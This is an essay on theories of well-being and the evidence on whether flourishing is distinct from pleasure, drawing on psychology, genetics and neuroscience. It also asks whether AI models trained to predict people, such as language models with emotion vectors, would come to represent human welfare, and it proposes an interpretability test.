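The smoker would pay to lose her craving, so she has a desire about one of her own desires. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made such desires central to his 1971 account of free will. He imagined an unwilling addict, who hates his craving and wishes it didn't move him to act, and a willing addict, who wouldn't change his craving if he could. A desire theorist can use this distinction to count only the desires a person is content to have. Satisfying the craving would then not make the smoker or the unwilling addict better off.

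This seems to describe a real psychological difference. Robinson and Berridge accept that the frontal cortex helps people restrain their urges and that impairing it can make addiction worse. An urge and the effort to resist it therefore depend on partly different systems. But a person can resist an urge she is content to have, such as an urge to laugh during a funeral, so a brain scan that showed restraint would not show that she rejected the desire.

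The proposal also relies heavily on attitudes that may be mistaken. The willing addict might approve of his craving because his friends all use the drug and he can't imagine another life. The philosopher Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, and asked what gives it any special authority. He thought a person's values matter more than which of her desires is about another. If so, a craving is alien to the smoker because she judges smoking to be bad, and the theory relies on her judgment of what is good.

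That judgment can be wrong too. A woman with anorexia may feel hungry, wish she didn't, and sincerely believe she would be better off without the hunger. She regards her hunger much as the smoker regards her craving. Anyone who tells her to trust the hunger and tells the smoker to resist the craving is relying on a view about what food and cigarettes do for people.

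## Whether flourishing shows up as something distinct

Food and cigarettes differ mainly in their effect on a person's flourishing. Experiments in animals separated "wanting" from "liking", but researchers have no similar experiment for flourishing. The evidence on whether flourishing is distinct therefore comes from questionnaires, genetic studies, brain scans and surveys that follow people for years.

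### Two kinds of questionnaire

Psychologists call pleasure and satisfaction "hedonic well-being". They call meaning, growth and functioning well "eudaimonic well-being", after Aristotle's word for a good life. Ed Diener's 1984 model, the most influential hedonic one, covers how satisfied people are with their lives, how often they feel pleasant emotions and how rarely they feel unpleasant ones. Carol Ryff's 1989 eudaimonic model has six parts: self-acceptance, good relationships, autonomy, personal growth, purpose, and the ability to manage everyday demands.

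A widower who is often sad but finds great purpose in raising his grandson should score low on the first kind of scale and fairly high on the second. If many people were like him, the two kinds of score would be only weakly related.

They are strongly related. In *Measuring well-being* (2017), Goodman, Disabato and colleagues gave 517 American adults questionnaires based on Diener's model and on PERMA, Martin Seligman's model of flourishing (positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment). The table shows how strongly each PERMA element correlated with two of the hedonic measures, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

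| PERMA scale | Correlation with life satisfaction | Correlation with happiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive emotions | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Relationships | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Meaning | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Accomplishment | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Engagement | 0.38 | 0.49 |

Careless or arbitrary answers make correlations look weaker than they are:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

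Reliability is the share of a scale's variation that isn't random error. Two scales with a true correlation of 0.9 and reliabilities of 0.8 would have an observed correlation of only 0.72. Factor analysis deals with this by estimating what a group of scales has in common and ignoring the rest. The correlation between two such common factors is called a latent correlation. It was 0.98 between Diener's model and PERMA, and still 0.95 when the researchers removed happiness and positive emotions, so the correlation isn't so high just because both models include cheerfulness. Goodman and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 7,617 people by some of the same researchers, in which hedonic and eudaimonic factors correlated above 0.90 in each of seven world regions.

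The researchers then searched statistically for groups of people with similar answers. They found three, which scored low, medium or high on everything. No group resembled the widower. The smallest group's profile is an average of 103 people, so it could hide a few like him, or like Bishop's Sue, who has a thriving network but no pleasure. But such people can't have been common in this sample.

### One factor or several

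The 0.98 correlation depends partly on the type of factor analysis. In a confirmatory analysis, researchers decide beforehand which factor each scale belongs to. If they assign relationships to flourishing, and good relationships are also closely tied to happiness, the analysis can represent that tie only by raising the correlation between the two factors. An exploratory analysis lets every scale count toward both factors. When Goodman and colleagues ran one, the correlation fell to 0.85. Relationships grouped with happiness and life satisfaction in one factor, while engagement, meaning and accomplishment formed the other.

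Other researchers have found a larger drop in correlation. *The hierarchical framework of wellbeing (HiFWB)* (Disabato, Goodman and Kashdan, 2025) reports latent correlations of 0.62 to 0.98 from confirmatory analyses of several models. Exploratory analyses by Mohsen Joshanloo instead found three factors, for subjective, psychological and social well-being, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.60. He and his colleagues replicated this structure in five countries. Here too, some scales grouped differently than their designers had intended, with self-acceptance and the ability to manage everyday demands going more with satisfaction than with purpose.

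*A two-dimensional conceptual framework for understanding mental well-being* maps questionnaires by how their scores vary together. Autonomy, growth and purpose are farthest from mood and satisfaction, while relationships and self-acceptance are less clearly separated from them. These results suggest there is more than one thing to measure, but the division doesn't match the one philosophers draw between pleasure and flourishing. For example, friendship is on nearly every list of the goods that make up flourishing, but in Goodman's data it correlates with feeling happy.

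Disabato and colleagues propose a hierarchy to accommodate both sets of findings. A general factor, "h", is at the top, and they compare it to the general factor in intelligence research. The next level down is broad perspectives on well-being, followed by their contents, then specific characteristics such as positive emotion or purpose. In one study of 7,521 people, a general factor captured most of the overlap among 14 characteristics, and the correlations that remained averaged only 0.04 to 0.08. They still regard positive emotion and meaning as clearly different things, although the two often correlate at 0.38 to 0.54 and people in laboratory tasks find more meaning in life when they are in a good mood.

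Meaning and happiness can be highly correlated and still be distinct, as with ratings of wanting and liking. The latent correlation also leaves out whatever is unique to each scale, so it can't show that meaning contains nothing beyond happiness.

A general factor doesn't explain why the scores are correlated either. The cause might be a single underlying state, or a cheerful temperament that raises every score, or separate goods that raise one another, as Boyd and Bishop suppose. All three would produce much the same correlations in a survey taken at one time.

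Another problem is that these questionnaires measure how people's lives seem to them. Disabato and colleagues define general well-being as "the experience of personally valued fulfillment within one's life". The contented cult member would presumably report plenty of meaning, good relationships and accomplishment. An objective list theorist would want to know whether his friends were really friends and whether he had accomplished anything. If hedonic and eudaimonic questionnaires both measure a person's feelings about her life, their agreement is less surprising and is weak evidence about flourishing in the fuller sense.

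### What the genes have in common

Genetic data can help here, because two questions that measure exactly the same thing should have the same genetic influences. Baselmans and Bartels (2018), in *A genetic perspective on the relationship between eudaimonic –and hedonic well-being*, used DNA and survey answers from the UK Biobank, a large health database. They measured hedonic well-being by how happy people said they were in general (about 222,000 answers), and eudaimonic well-being by how meaningful people felt their lives to be (about 108,000 answers).

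Answers to the questions about happiness and meaning had a correlation of 0.53. Their genetic correlation, which measures how far the genetic variants that raise one answer also raise the other, was 0.78. The Biobank had collected answers to the happiness question twice, and the genetic correlation between those two sets was 0.99. So meaning shares much of its genetic basis with happiness, but the two questions measure partly different things.

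The genetic correlation of 0.78 measures how similar the genetic influences on the two answers are, not how much of the overlap between the answers genes explain. The variants in this study accounted for only about 6 percent of the differences between people in either answer, so they contributed about 0.05 (0.78 × 0.06) of the observed correlation of 0.53. In twin studies, which capture more kinds of genetic influence, genes account for 30 to 64 percent of the differences, so the full genetic contribution to the correlation is probably much larger.

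Baselmans and Bartels conclude that their results support two highly correlated factors, which diverge under different circumstances. They couldn't tell whether the shared genes affect happiness and meaning separately or affect one through the other. A gene that made people sociable, for instance, might give them more friends, who might then make their lives both happier and more meaningful.

### Mill's higher pleasures

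Some hedonists have tried to explain flourishing in terms of pleasure. John Stuart Mill, answering the charge that hedonism is a doctrine fit for pigs, argued that the pleasures of intellect, imagination and moral feeling are higher than those of the body, and that people who know both kinds wouldn't give up the higher for any amount of the lower. If he was right, a flourishing life might be one rich in higher pleasures, and these might have their own signature in the brain.

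Crisp and Kringelbach (2017), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited*, argue that the neuroscience counts against Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures. They describe a "bolt-on" view, on which the brain makes any experience pleasant, whether drinking lemonade or hearing an opera, by adding activity in the same pleasure circuits. They contrast this with a "dissimilarity" view, on which different pleasures have different circuits. Mill's distinction needs something like the dissimilarity view, at least if pleasantness is a feeling and higher pleasures are supposed to have a different kind of pleasantness.

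Crisp and Kringelbach think the evidence favors the bolt-on view. Brain scans show overlapping activity for food, sex, drugs, loved ones, music and art. Evolution tends to reuse existing machinery, so newer pleasures probably depend on the circuits for older ones. A common currency would also help the brain choose between staying at the opera and going home to feed the children.

The last of these arguments has the same weakness as Carruthers's argument from choice, since a common scale of value would be enough to make the comparison. There is also tentative evidence that pleasures are dissimilar. Pleasant tastes and pleasant sights produce mostly different brain activity, and drugs that act on dopamine changed people's ratings of music in one study but not ratings of chocolate milk in another.

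Crisp and Kringelbach concede that thought and pleasure might combine into an experience unlike either, as when someone follows the argument of a book with delight. They consider this unlikely, because evolution would have had no need for it, but accept that until scientists know more about consciousness, the question is mostly one for introspection and philosophical argument.

Even if they are right about pleasure, they have not shown that opera and lemonade are equally good for people. Someone could hold that understanding an opera is better for a person than quenching a thirst, even though both are pleasant in the same way. She would then be an objective list theorist, and would have to look for the extra value outside the pleasure.

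### A place for meaning in the brain

Berridge and Kringelbach (2011), in *Building a neuroscience of pleasure and well-being*, treat pleasure and meaning as two ingredients of happiness. They had a fairly detailed account of pleasure, based on the hedonic hotspots and on evidence that abstract pleasures use much of the same circuitry as sensory ones, but only a strategy for studying meaning. Since people who feel more pleasure usually report more meaning, the brain activity that accompanies pleasure might lead researchers to the activity that accompanies meaning.

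A brain measure chosen because it tracks both happiness and meaning can't show that they differ. To find out whether flourishing is distinct, researchers would need a measure that tracked meaning among people who were equally happy.

More specifically, Berridge and Kringelbach wondered whether the default mode network might connect pleasure with a sense of meaning, an idea they called "highly speculative". This set of connected brain regions is active when people aren't busy with a task and seems to be involved in thinking about oneself. Parts of it overlap with the pleasure circuits and contain many opioid receptors. *If you're happy and you know it* describes a study of brain activity while people judged their own well-being, including their mood, competence, sense of meaning and social support. Such judgments also engage the network. But people who think their lives are pointless are also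 thinking about themselves, so activity in the network may reflect the act of assessing a life rather than how well it is going.

Depression provides better evidence that something broader than momentary pleasure matters. Berridge and Kringelbach report that most patients who have supposedly lost the capacity for pleasure to depression or schizophrenia still rate the taste of sugar about as highly as other people do. They suggest that these patients still have basic pleasures but no longer value them as much. A researcher who measured only responses to sweetness might therefore judge a severely depressed woman to be doing fine. But she may have lost an ability to appreciate or look forward to things, and that loss would be only weak evidence that healthy people have a separate brain state of flourishing.

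### Why small scanning studies disagree

Many researchers have looked for such a state more directly by comparing people's brains with their scores on well-being questionnaires. *A systematic review of the neural correlates of well-being* (2023) covers 56 of these studies and finds no consistent associations between well-being and brain structure or activity. Recordings of electrical activity did suggest that happier people have relatively more activity on the left side of the brain, but only 11 studies had examined this.

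Luo, Lay and colleagues (2025) thought earlier reviews had missed patterns because they mixed definitions and mostly left out studies of people performing tasks. Their paper, *Human neural correlates of emotional well-being (EWB)*, combined 14 task studies, seven studies of people at rest and seven of brain structure. In the task studies, well-being was associated with activity in the left pallidum. In rats, part of the pallidum contains one of the "liking" hotspots. The other studies linked well-being to the insula, which helps people sense the state of their bodies, and to a region involved in understanding other people.

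These results are tentative. The method identifies where significant findings from different studies coincide, so null results for the same location carry no weight. Guidelines recommend combining at least 8 to 17 experiments, depending on the statistical threshold, and two of the three sets had only seven. Luo and colleagues also defined well-being to include positive emotion, life satisfaction, quality of life, meaning and the pursuit of goals, so their analysis could at best locate the mixture. They interpret the pallidum result as reflecting reward.

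Small samples probably explain much of the disagreement. For example, Jung, Pae and colleagues (2022) scanned 70 people for *A multimodal study regarding neural correlates of the subjective well-being*. In a sample that size, a single correlation has to reach about 0.24 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, and it has to be even larger when researchers test thousands of points in the brain. Marek and colleagues (2022) analyzed scans of about 50,000 people and found that the typical correlation between a brain feature and a psychological trait was around 0.01, and the largest that replicated was 0.16.

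If the true correlation between well-being and the thickness of some brain region were 0.16, a study of 70 people would detect it only about one time in four, and only when chance had inflated the estimate by half or more. A second team looking for an effect of the inflated size would usually fail to find it, while other teams would find different regions by chance. To detect a smaller correlation of 0.06 four times out of five, researchers would need roughly 2,200 people.

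The failure to find a consistent signature is therefore weak evidence that none exists. If two people give different answers when asked whether their lives are meaningful, their brains must differ somehow. But the difference may be spread across many regions and vary from person to person, since one person may find meaning in faith and another in scientific work. Most imaging studies have also examined only one aspect of well-being. *Neural correlates of well-being in young adults* (2025) is an exception that measures five areas separately, including family relationships, coping with stress, and having impact and purpose. Until large studies compare several aspects of well-being, there will be little evidence that flourishing has its own neural state.

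### Following the same people for years

The cluster theories don't need a special brain state, only goods that support one another over time. The simplest test of this uses two surveys of the same people:

S₂ = a + bS₁ + cF₁ + ε

S₁ and S₂ are a person's satisfaction in the first and second survey, F₁ is how well she was functioning in the first, a is a constant and ε is everything else. The coefficient b measures how much satisfaction persists. If c is positive, people who were functioning better at the start became more satisfied than others who had started out equally satisfied. Researchers then swap the roles of S and F to see whether satisfaction also predicts later functioning, because in a self-sustaining cluster each must predict the other.

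Baselmans and Bartels cite three studies that found stronger evidence that psychological well-being, in Ryff's sense, leads to satisfaction than for the reverse. If the effect ran only one way, it would fit hedonism better than it fits Bishop's loops. But the findings don't rule out an effect in the other direction, and a loop can work with one strong link and one weak one.

Studies of health provide longer-term evidence. Luo and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 136,000 people in which a strong sense of purpose was associated with a 17 percent lower risk of death, and another of more than 214,000 people that linked meaning and purpose to a lower risk of dementia. Perhaps purpose leads people to get out of the house and take their medicine. But an undiagnosed illness can also drain a person's energy and make her plans seem pointless, in which case her low sense of purpose is an early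 symptom.

Temperament is a problem for all these studies. A survey measures a woman's cheerfulness imperfectly, so her answers about friends and purpose contain extra information about how cheerful she is. Those answers could predict her later satisfaction even if friends and purpose did nothing for her. Researchers who survey the same people three or more times can compare each person with her own average and check whether she tends to be healthier than usual after a year in which she had more friends than usual. A lifelong cheerful disposition can't explain such a pattern, although a new job or a recent move still could.

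There is also evidence that gains in happiness fade. *Consistent effects of the genetics of happiness across the lifespan and ancestries* mentions findings that people's happiness stays fairly stable over time, even after they win a lottery or have a serious accident. This seems to count against the prediction that gains in one good will last, but Bishop can reply that a strong network recovers from shocks. An accident victim's friends, work and marriage might restore her happiness. To distinguish this from the effect of a fixed temperament, researchers could compare accident victims who kept those supports with victims who had already lost them. If both groups recovered equally well, the supports would not explain the recovery.

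More happiness may not always help the other goods, either. Berridge and Kringelbach cite evidence that people who rate their happiness above 8 out of 10 tend to do somewhat worse in education, wealth and political participation than slightly less happy people. Boyd's condition that people pursue each good in moderation allows for this, but a single score in which more is always better would misdescribe the cluster.

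The Global Flourishing Study is better suited to these questions than most earlier surveys. It follows about 200,000 people in 22 countries and asks them about happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. A single round can show only that these are correlated, but repeated rounds let researchers check whether a change in one precedes a change in another, and whether the order is the same in Japan as in Brazil. Because the study relies on self-reports, researchers would still need to combine it with medical and employment records to show that people's lives had improved, and not just their opinion of them.

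### A state or a pattern

The evidence favors treating flourishing as a distinct pattern in whole lives rather than a distinct state of the brain. People's reports of purpose, friendship, satisfaction and pleasure are correlated across large samples, and meaning differs enough from happiness to have partly different genetic influences. No brain measure has been shown to track flourishing apart from pleasure. But the case for the pattern is incomplete, because researchers have much stronger evidence that these goods occur together than that they sustain one another. If temperament explained most of the correlation, flourishing would be a convenient label for several good things rather than a brain state or a self-sustaining pattern.

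A model built from brains alone would capture only part of such a pattern. Two women might each run a bakery with a business partner they trust, where one partner is honest and the other has been emptying the firm's account. The women's brains could still be in the same state, with the same confidence and plans. On Bishop's theory, the deceived woman's network is much more fragile because of her firm's finances and her partner's intentions, which are outside her brain.

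The model could still do well much of the time. People usually know roughly how their marriages, friendships and jobs are going, so their brains contain a great deal of information about their lives. A woman's expectation that her sister would take her in if she lost her home is a fair guide to whether the sister would. The model would make mistakes about people whose beliefs don't match the facts, such as those who have been deceived or flattered, or who don't yet know about a tumor. Scanning them every year would show how their brains changed, but the model would detect the theft only when the baker found out. Detecting it sooner would require data about the partner and the accounts.

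## Whether a model that predicts people would represent their welfare

Suppose developers had data about the partner and the accounts, and about the health, work, messages and brains of millions of other people. They could train one model to forecast what happens to everyone in the data, without telling it which lives were going well. The baker's friends rely on some idea of how she is doing when they guess what she will do next, and the model might form a similar concept because it improved the forecasts.

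### The natural abstraction hypothesis

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many different learning systems would form the same concepts because those concepts summarize the world efficiently. *Alignment By Default* uses trees as an example. The exact position of each cell in an oak barely affects anything far away, because countless other influences outweigh it. Someone who knows only that the object is a large oak can still predict its shade, its acorns and next year's leaves. Neural networks of many designs have learned a simple internal marker for trees, such as a single unit that activates when a picture contains one.

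Wentworth argues that human values could be a natural abstraction even though they are a messy product of evolution, because trees are just as messy and are still a natural abstraction. He compares a person's values to a tree's branching pattern, which is one part of a good summary of the tree.

*The Plan* (2025) describes a case in which physics determines the best summary. Molecules in a box keep colliding, and each collision magnifies any uncertainty about where they are going. Soon the only facts that still help predict the gas are its energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box, however intelligent the observer is.

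Welfare might summarize many facts about a person, as Bishop's theory implies. Someone who knew that a woman was doing badly might expect her to miss deadlines at work, recover slowly from surgery and call her sister less often. The general factor in well-being questionnaires fits this idea.

Some evidence suggests that learning systems form similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they didn't already have most of the concept. Engineers can also join parts of separately trained neural networks and get a working system, so the networks must represent many things in compatible ways. But these successes mostly involve concepts that are much easier to check than welfare.

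### When two models must share a concept

Two models can make exactly the same predictions and still work differently inside. Wentworth and Lorell asked when a concept in one model must nevertheless be recoverable from the other. They consider two models that agree about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each model explains the connection between the observations with a hidden variable, Λ. For a gas, X₁ and X₂ could be the detailed states of two separate regions of the box, and Λ could be the temperature. The proof uses two conditions:

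- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). If an observer already knows the temperature, studying one region tells her nothing more about the other.
- Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the uncertainty that remains about Λ. Either region alone is enough to reveal the temperature.

Both models' variables must satisfy mediation. We can then be sure of working out the first variable from the second, whatever the second is, if and only if the first also satisfies redundancy. This is because information that appears in both regions must pass through whatever connects them, so any variable that fully explains the connection contains that information. A version of the result holds when the conditions are only approximately true.

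Welfare doesn't satisfy these conditions well. Let X₁ be a woman's medical records and X₂ her messages to friends. Her medical records may not show that she is lonely, so redundancy fails. Mediation fails too, because a broken leg would appear in both, and knowing how well her life was going overall wouldn't explain why.

The proof still gives some support to the weaker claim that a good predictor would probably distinguish a life in collapse from an ordinary one. A severe depression might be recognizable from a person's sleep, her spending or her messages. Any model that fully explained how these records were connected would then have to contain information about the depression. The theorem does not show that the model would also represent whether an ordinary life would go slightly better with more friends or more money.

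The result also depends on how researchers divide the data. If X₁ and X₂ were two years of the woman's life instead of two kinds of record, the information common to both might be her temperament or her native language. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the information is present. Wentworth acknowledges in *The Plan* that the theory explains much less about how a system would represent it.

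### Welfare and its neighbors

*Some thoughts on human abstractions*, an essay about what language models learn from human text, argues that a predictor would learn how people judge things, including their mistakes. For example, if a convincing fake would fool a person who is sorting objects into trees and other things, a model that predicts her answers has to call the fake a tree. The answers she would give after years of studying biology are less useful for predicting what she says today. They may not be well defined either, since her studies might never lead to a final answer.

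People are just as fallible when they judge one another's lives. Everyone around the contented cult member thinks he is thriving, and a model would best predict their remarks by representing what they think. If it learned from text by many kinds of people, it might represent a blend of their standards, or several separate standards, as pluralists about welfare would expect.

This objection is weaker against a model that forecasts events as well as opinions. If such a model had access to the baker's accounts, it could forecast better by representing both her real situation and what her friends believe about it. But some facts never affect the data. If a man's closest friend secretly despised him and died without revealing it, representing the contempt might not improve any forecast. An objective list theorist could still think the contempt made the man's life worse.

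Many other quantities predict people's behavior nearly as well as welfare does, including mood, health, income, reputation and satisfaction. Suppose two of these had a correlation of 0.95 across the population. Only about a tenth of the variation in one would be independent of the other (1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.10), so a model that already represented one would gain little by representing the second. Training tends to stop improving a network once it has found one good solution. The network might therefore use mood instead of welfare, and the resulting errors would be too rare for training to correct.

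A third doubt is that a concept can be natural for one system and not for another. *Abstractions are not Natural* points out that a system that can't detect color won't form the concept "blue", even if it observes the same world as a system that can. Similarly, a bank's model that receives only transaction data may not need to distinguish a dinner with friends from a dinner alone.

The data could also come from too narrow a range of lives. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* traces friendship to our ancestors' need for allies, and suggests that a species better at mathematics might have formed alliances by calculating kinship instead. A model that learned from such a species, or from animals in general, would be unlikely to form the human concept of a good life. A model could still learn that concept from data on modern humans. But the concept might be unclear when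 applied to people unlike any in the data, such as smokers who took the pill that made cigarettes harmless and delightful.

*The AI is the model* raises a problem for extracting a concept of welfare from a model that predicts people. To represent that a man wants to go to the gym, a model needs some idea of what a gym means to him, and of his plans, habits and friends, because his wants make sense only in that context. Similarly, a representation of how well a friendship was going might be spread across everything the model had learned about the two friends. The model could then contain information about welfare without having a compact welfare component that developers could connect to another system.

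### Two players with the same habits

An invented example shows how a perfect forecaster of behavior could fail to represent enjoyment. Ruth and Vera both play a game on their phones. How long each plays depends entirely on the pull of the game that day, which changes by a simple rule:

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + 0.2(e − pₜ) + s

Here pₜ is the pull on day t and e is how much the person enjoys playing. Each day the pull moves a fifth of the way toward e. The last term, s, is sensitization, which adds to the pull but not to the enjoyment. Ruth has an enjoyment of 2 and no sensitization, while Vera has an enjoyment of 1 and a sensitization of 0.2. Both start with a pull of zero.

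| Day | Change for Ruth | Change for Vera | New pull for both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 × (2 − 0) = 0.4 | 0.2 × (1 − 0) + 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 × (2 − 0.4) = 0.32 | 0.2 × (1 − 0.4) + 0.2 = 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.2 × (2 − 0.72) = 0.256 | 0.2 × (1 − 0.72) + 0.2 = 0.256 | 0.976 |
| Eventually | 0.2 × (2 − 2) = 0 | 0.2 × (1 − 2) + 0.2 = 0 | 2 |

They play for the same length of time every day, and both settle at a pull of 2. The pull settles at e + 5s, so many other combinations of enjoyment and sensitization would look the same. A third player with an enjoyment of −1 and a sensitization of 0.6 would also settle at 2, although she dislikes the game. More days of records would not help anyone tell the three apart.

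Researchers could tell Ruth and Vera apart in two ways. They could give both a drug that blocks sensitization, which would leave Ruth's pull at 2 while Vera's fell to 1.8 on the first day, 1.64 on the second, and eventually to 1. They could also measure enjoyment directly, and would get 2 for Ruth and 1 for Vera.

In Wentworth and Lorell's terms, the natural summary of these records is the pull and the level at which it will settle. Anyone could work out both from a few days of play, and only they link past play to future play. Enjoyment meets neither condition, so a model could find the right abstraction for its data and still miss the one a hedonist cares about.

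Real people leave more evidence than Ruth and Vera do. The smoker, for example, complains about her craving. Sensitization also depends on settings and cues, so a sensitized person's behavior may change more than other people's when those are absent. A model with enough of this information might learn to distinguish craving from enjoyment. Without it, the model would probably do best to assume that a person who plays a lot enjoys playing, because that is true of most people, though not of Vera.

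A model of brains has a better chance, because enjoyment and sensitization should affect different brain activity even when they produce the same behavior. But the measurements must be fine enough to detect this, and the "liking" hotspots in rats are tiny. Someone would also have to find out which of the model's variables represented enjoyment, by comparing them with people's reports or the effects of drugs. Even then, a hedonist would conclude that the game benefited Ruth more than Vera, while someone who counted every desire equally might conclude that it benefited them equally.

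### Models of behavior

In 2021, Bonometti, Ruiz and colleagues built something close to the model in this example. For *Approximating the Manifold Structure of Attributed Incentive Salience*, they trained a neural network on more than three million play histories from six video games. For each session, the network received the time since the last session, the session's length, how much of it the player spent actively playing, and how many actions she took. It forecast the same four quantities for the next session and the number of sessions still to come.

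The network averaged about 33 on a percentage measure of error, compared with about 41 for a method that always guessed the typical value. Bonometti and colleagues interpreted one of its internal layers as an approximation of "wanting". They set "liking" aside because it is hard to measure outside a laboratory. That was reasonable for a study of motivation, but it means the network would have put Ruth and Vera in the same state. Even "wanting" is an interpretation, since a player may also come back out of habit or because her friends are online.

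*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) presents Centaur, a much more general model of human choices. Centaur is Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained further on written transcripts of psychology experiments covering 160 tasks, about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. It predicted the choices of new participants better than the leading specialized models did, and its internal states matched people's brain activity more closely than the original Llama's did.

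Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step toward a unified theory of the mind. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, reply that it leads away from one, toward a model of behavior that leaves out cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether reproducing people's choices shows that a system works the way their minds do. It notes that each prompt contained a participant's entire session, so Centaur could use the participant's earlier choices to predict later ones.

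The critics' point matters for welfare because, as Ruth and Vera show, the same behavior can come from different underlying states. Centaur's match with brain activity is some evidence that it captures more than behavior, but the brain also processes words, colors and numbers during these tasks, and a model could match that activity without representing enjoyment. The data are a more basic limitation, because someone who chooses between two gambles in a laboratory reveals how she treats risk but little about whether she has friends or finds her work worthwhile.

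### Models of brains

Other models predict brain scans directly. In 2025 a team at Meta won an international competition with TRIBE, which predicts brain activity from the pictures, sound and dialogue of a film. The data came from four people who had watched dozens of hours of television and films in a scanner. The model received information only about the film and which of the four was watching. It might represent that a scene is sad, because sad scenes affect the brain in characteristic ways, but it had no way to represent that a viewer had just lost her job.

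Valence decoders work in the other direction. Researchers scan people during pleasant and unpleasant experiences, then train a program to tell the two apart by their patterns of brain activity. In 2023 Philip Kragel and colleagues published a pattern for pleasure that also responded to pleasant tastes and humor in people whose data they had not used to develop it. The response was weaker after naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors.

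A decoder like this might measure enjoyment directly, which would distinguish Ruth from Vera. But if the critics of Carruthers are right that brain regions associated with valence often compute value instead, some decoders may measure how much a person is prepared to do for something, and these would give Ruth and Vera the same score. The naloxone result is encouraging because opioids increase "liking" in rats, though they also increase eating. Testing decoders on people who strongly crave something they barely enjoy would be more informative.

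Decoders also register brief experiences, and a widower can laugh at a joke during the worst month of his life.

### Emotion concepts in a language model

Language models learn from an enormous amount of writing about people's lives, so they are more likely than a model of game sessions to have formed a concept of welfare. Researchers can also examine the models' internal activity in detail. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic looked for representations of emotion in the company's own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026).

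The researchers took 171 emotion words, such as "happy" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each word about characters who felt that emotion. They recorded the model's internal activity on each story as a list of numbers, averaged the lists for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them a direction, or "emotion vector", for each word, and they could then measure how strongly any new text activated it.

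The vectors responded to situations, not just emotional words. When the researchers changed only the dose in a user's message about taking Tylenol for back pain, fear-related vectors became more active as the dose became dangerous. The 171 vectors differed most by whether the emotion was positive or negative, and this difference closely matched people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are (r = 0.81). The second-largest difference was between intense and mild emotions, and it matched people's ratings of intensity less closely (r = 0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this arrangement surprising, because even simple methods that represent words by their contexts might produce a similar one.

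The vectors also affect which activities the model chooses. The researchers had it choose between pairs from a list of 64 and gave each activity a score like a chess rating. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this shows the model feels anything. Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms*, a comment by neuroscientists at Stanford, calls it debatable whether such findings can teach us about emotion in biological brains.

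These results make it quite likely that language models represent valence as a concept, which is different from representing how a particular person's life is going. A novelist may understand the word "despair" perfectly without knowing whether her neighbor is in despair. Even if she knew, she couldn't tell from that alone how the neighbor's life is going, because someone can despair for an afternoon in a life that is going well.

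The emotion vectors mostly track whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words. In one test, a user described plans for an anniversary party after saying that their ten-year marriage had been going really well in one version and really badly in the other. The party description was identical in both, but the earlier remark still affected the "happy" vector during it, especially in the later stages of the model's processing. Even so, the vectors were not a steady record of the user's state. When a text mentioned two people with different emotions and later referred back to one of them, the vector for that person's emotion became active again.

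Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a more lasting record of a character's emotion. They wrote dialogues in which a character had one of 15 emotions but might hide it or talk about something else, and they trained a classifier to identify the emotion from the model's activity. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it was right between 39 and 83 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most strongly had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the dialogues.

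This doesn't show that the model had lost track of the characters, because a language model can look back at earlier text and so may not need to keep a running record of anyone's mood. It might compute how a person's life is going only when that helps predict the next word. A search for welfare therefore has to look at those moments.

### A test for welfare

Researchers could start with short biographies in which a person's mood at the end differs from how well her life is going.

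| | Life going well | Life going badly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheerful final scene | A nurse jokes with the friends who helped her through an illness | The baker celebrates record sales while her partner empties the account |
| Sad final scene | A widower cries at a song, then collects the grandson he is happily raising | A man cries alone after losing his job and his last friend |

The researchers would give the model biographies that all end with the same dull sentence, such as one about waiting for a bus, and then ask it to forecast the person's next five years. They would record the model's activity as it began to answer, and train a simple classifier on that activity to separate the good lives from the bad ones. They would use only lives that hedonists, desire theorists and objective list theorists agree are good or agree are bad, so that the labels did not favor one theory.

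Next they would test the classifier on different kinds of trouble. If it had learned from stories about illness and money, it should also recognize loneliness and deception. It should work on letters, diaries and case notes as well as stories, since that was where the search for lasting emotions failed. And it should do better than classifiers for the person's mood, income, health, opinion of her own life, and her neighbors' opinion of it. The baker is a useful test case because she and her neighbors would all say she was doing well.

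Success would show that the information was present, but the model might not use it. The researchers could test this by strengthening or weakening the activity the classifier identified. If that activity represented welfare, the change should affect forecasts about health, marriage and recovery from setbacks together, but not forecasts about the bus. If the change affected only how cheerful the forecasts sounded, the researchers would have found another emotion vector.

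They could then run the classifier on cases where the theories disagree, such as the novelist on the experience machine or Bishop's miserable but successful Sue. The scores would indicate which theory's concept of welfare is closest to the model's, but not which theory is right.

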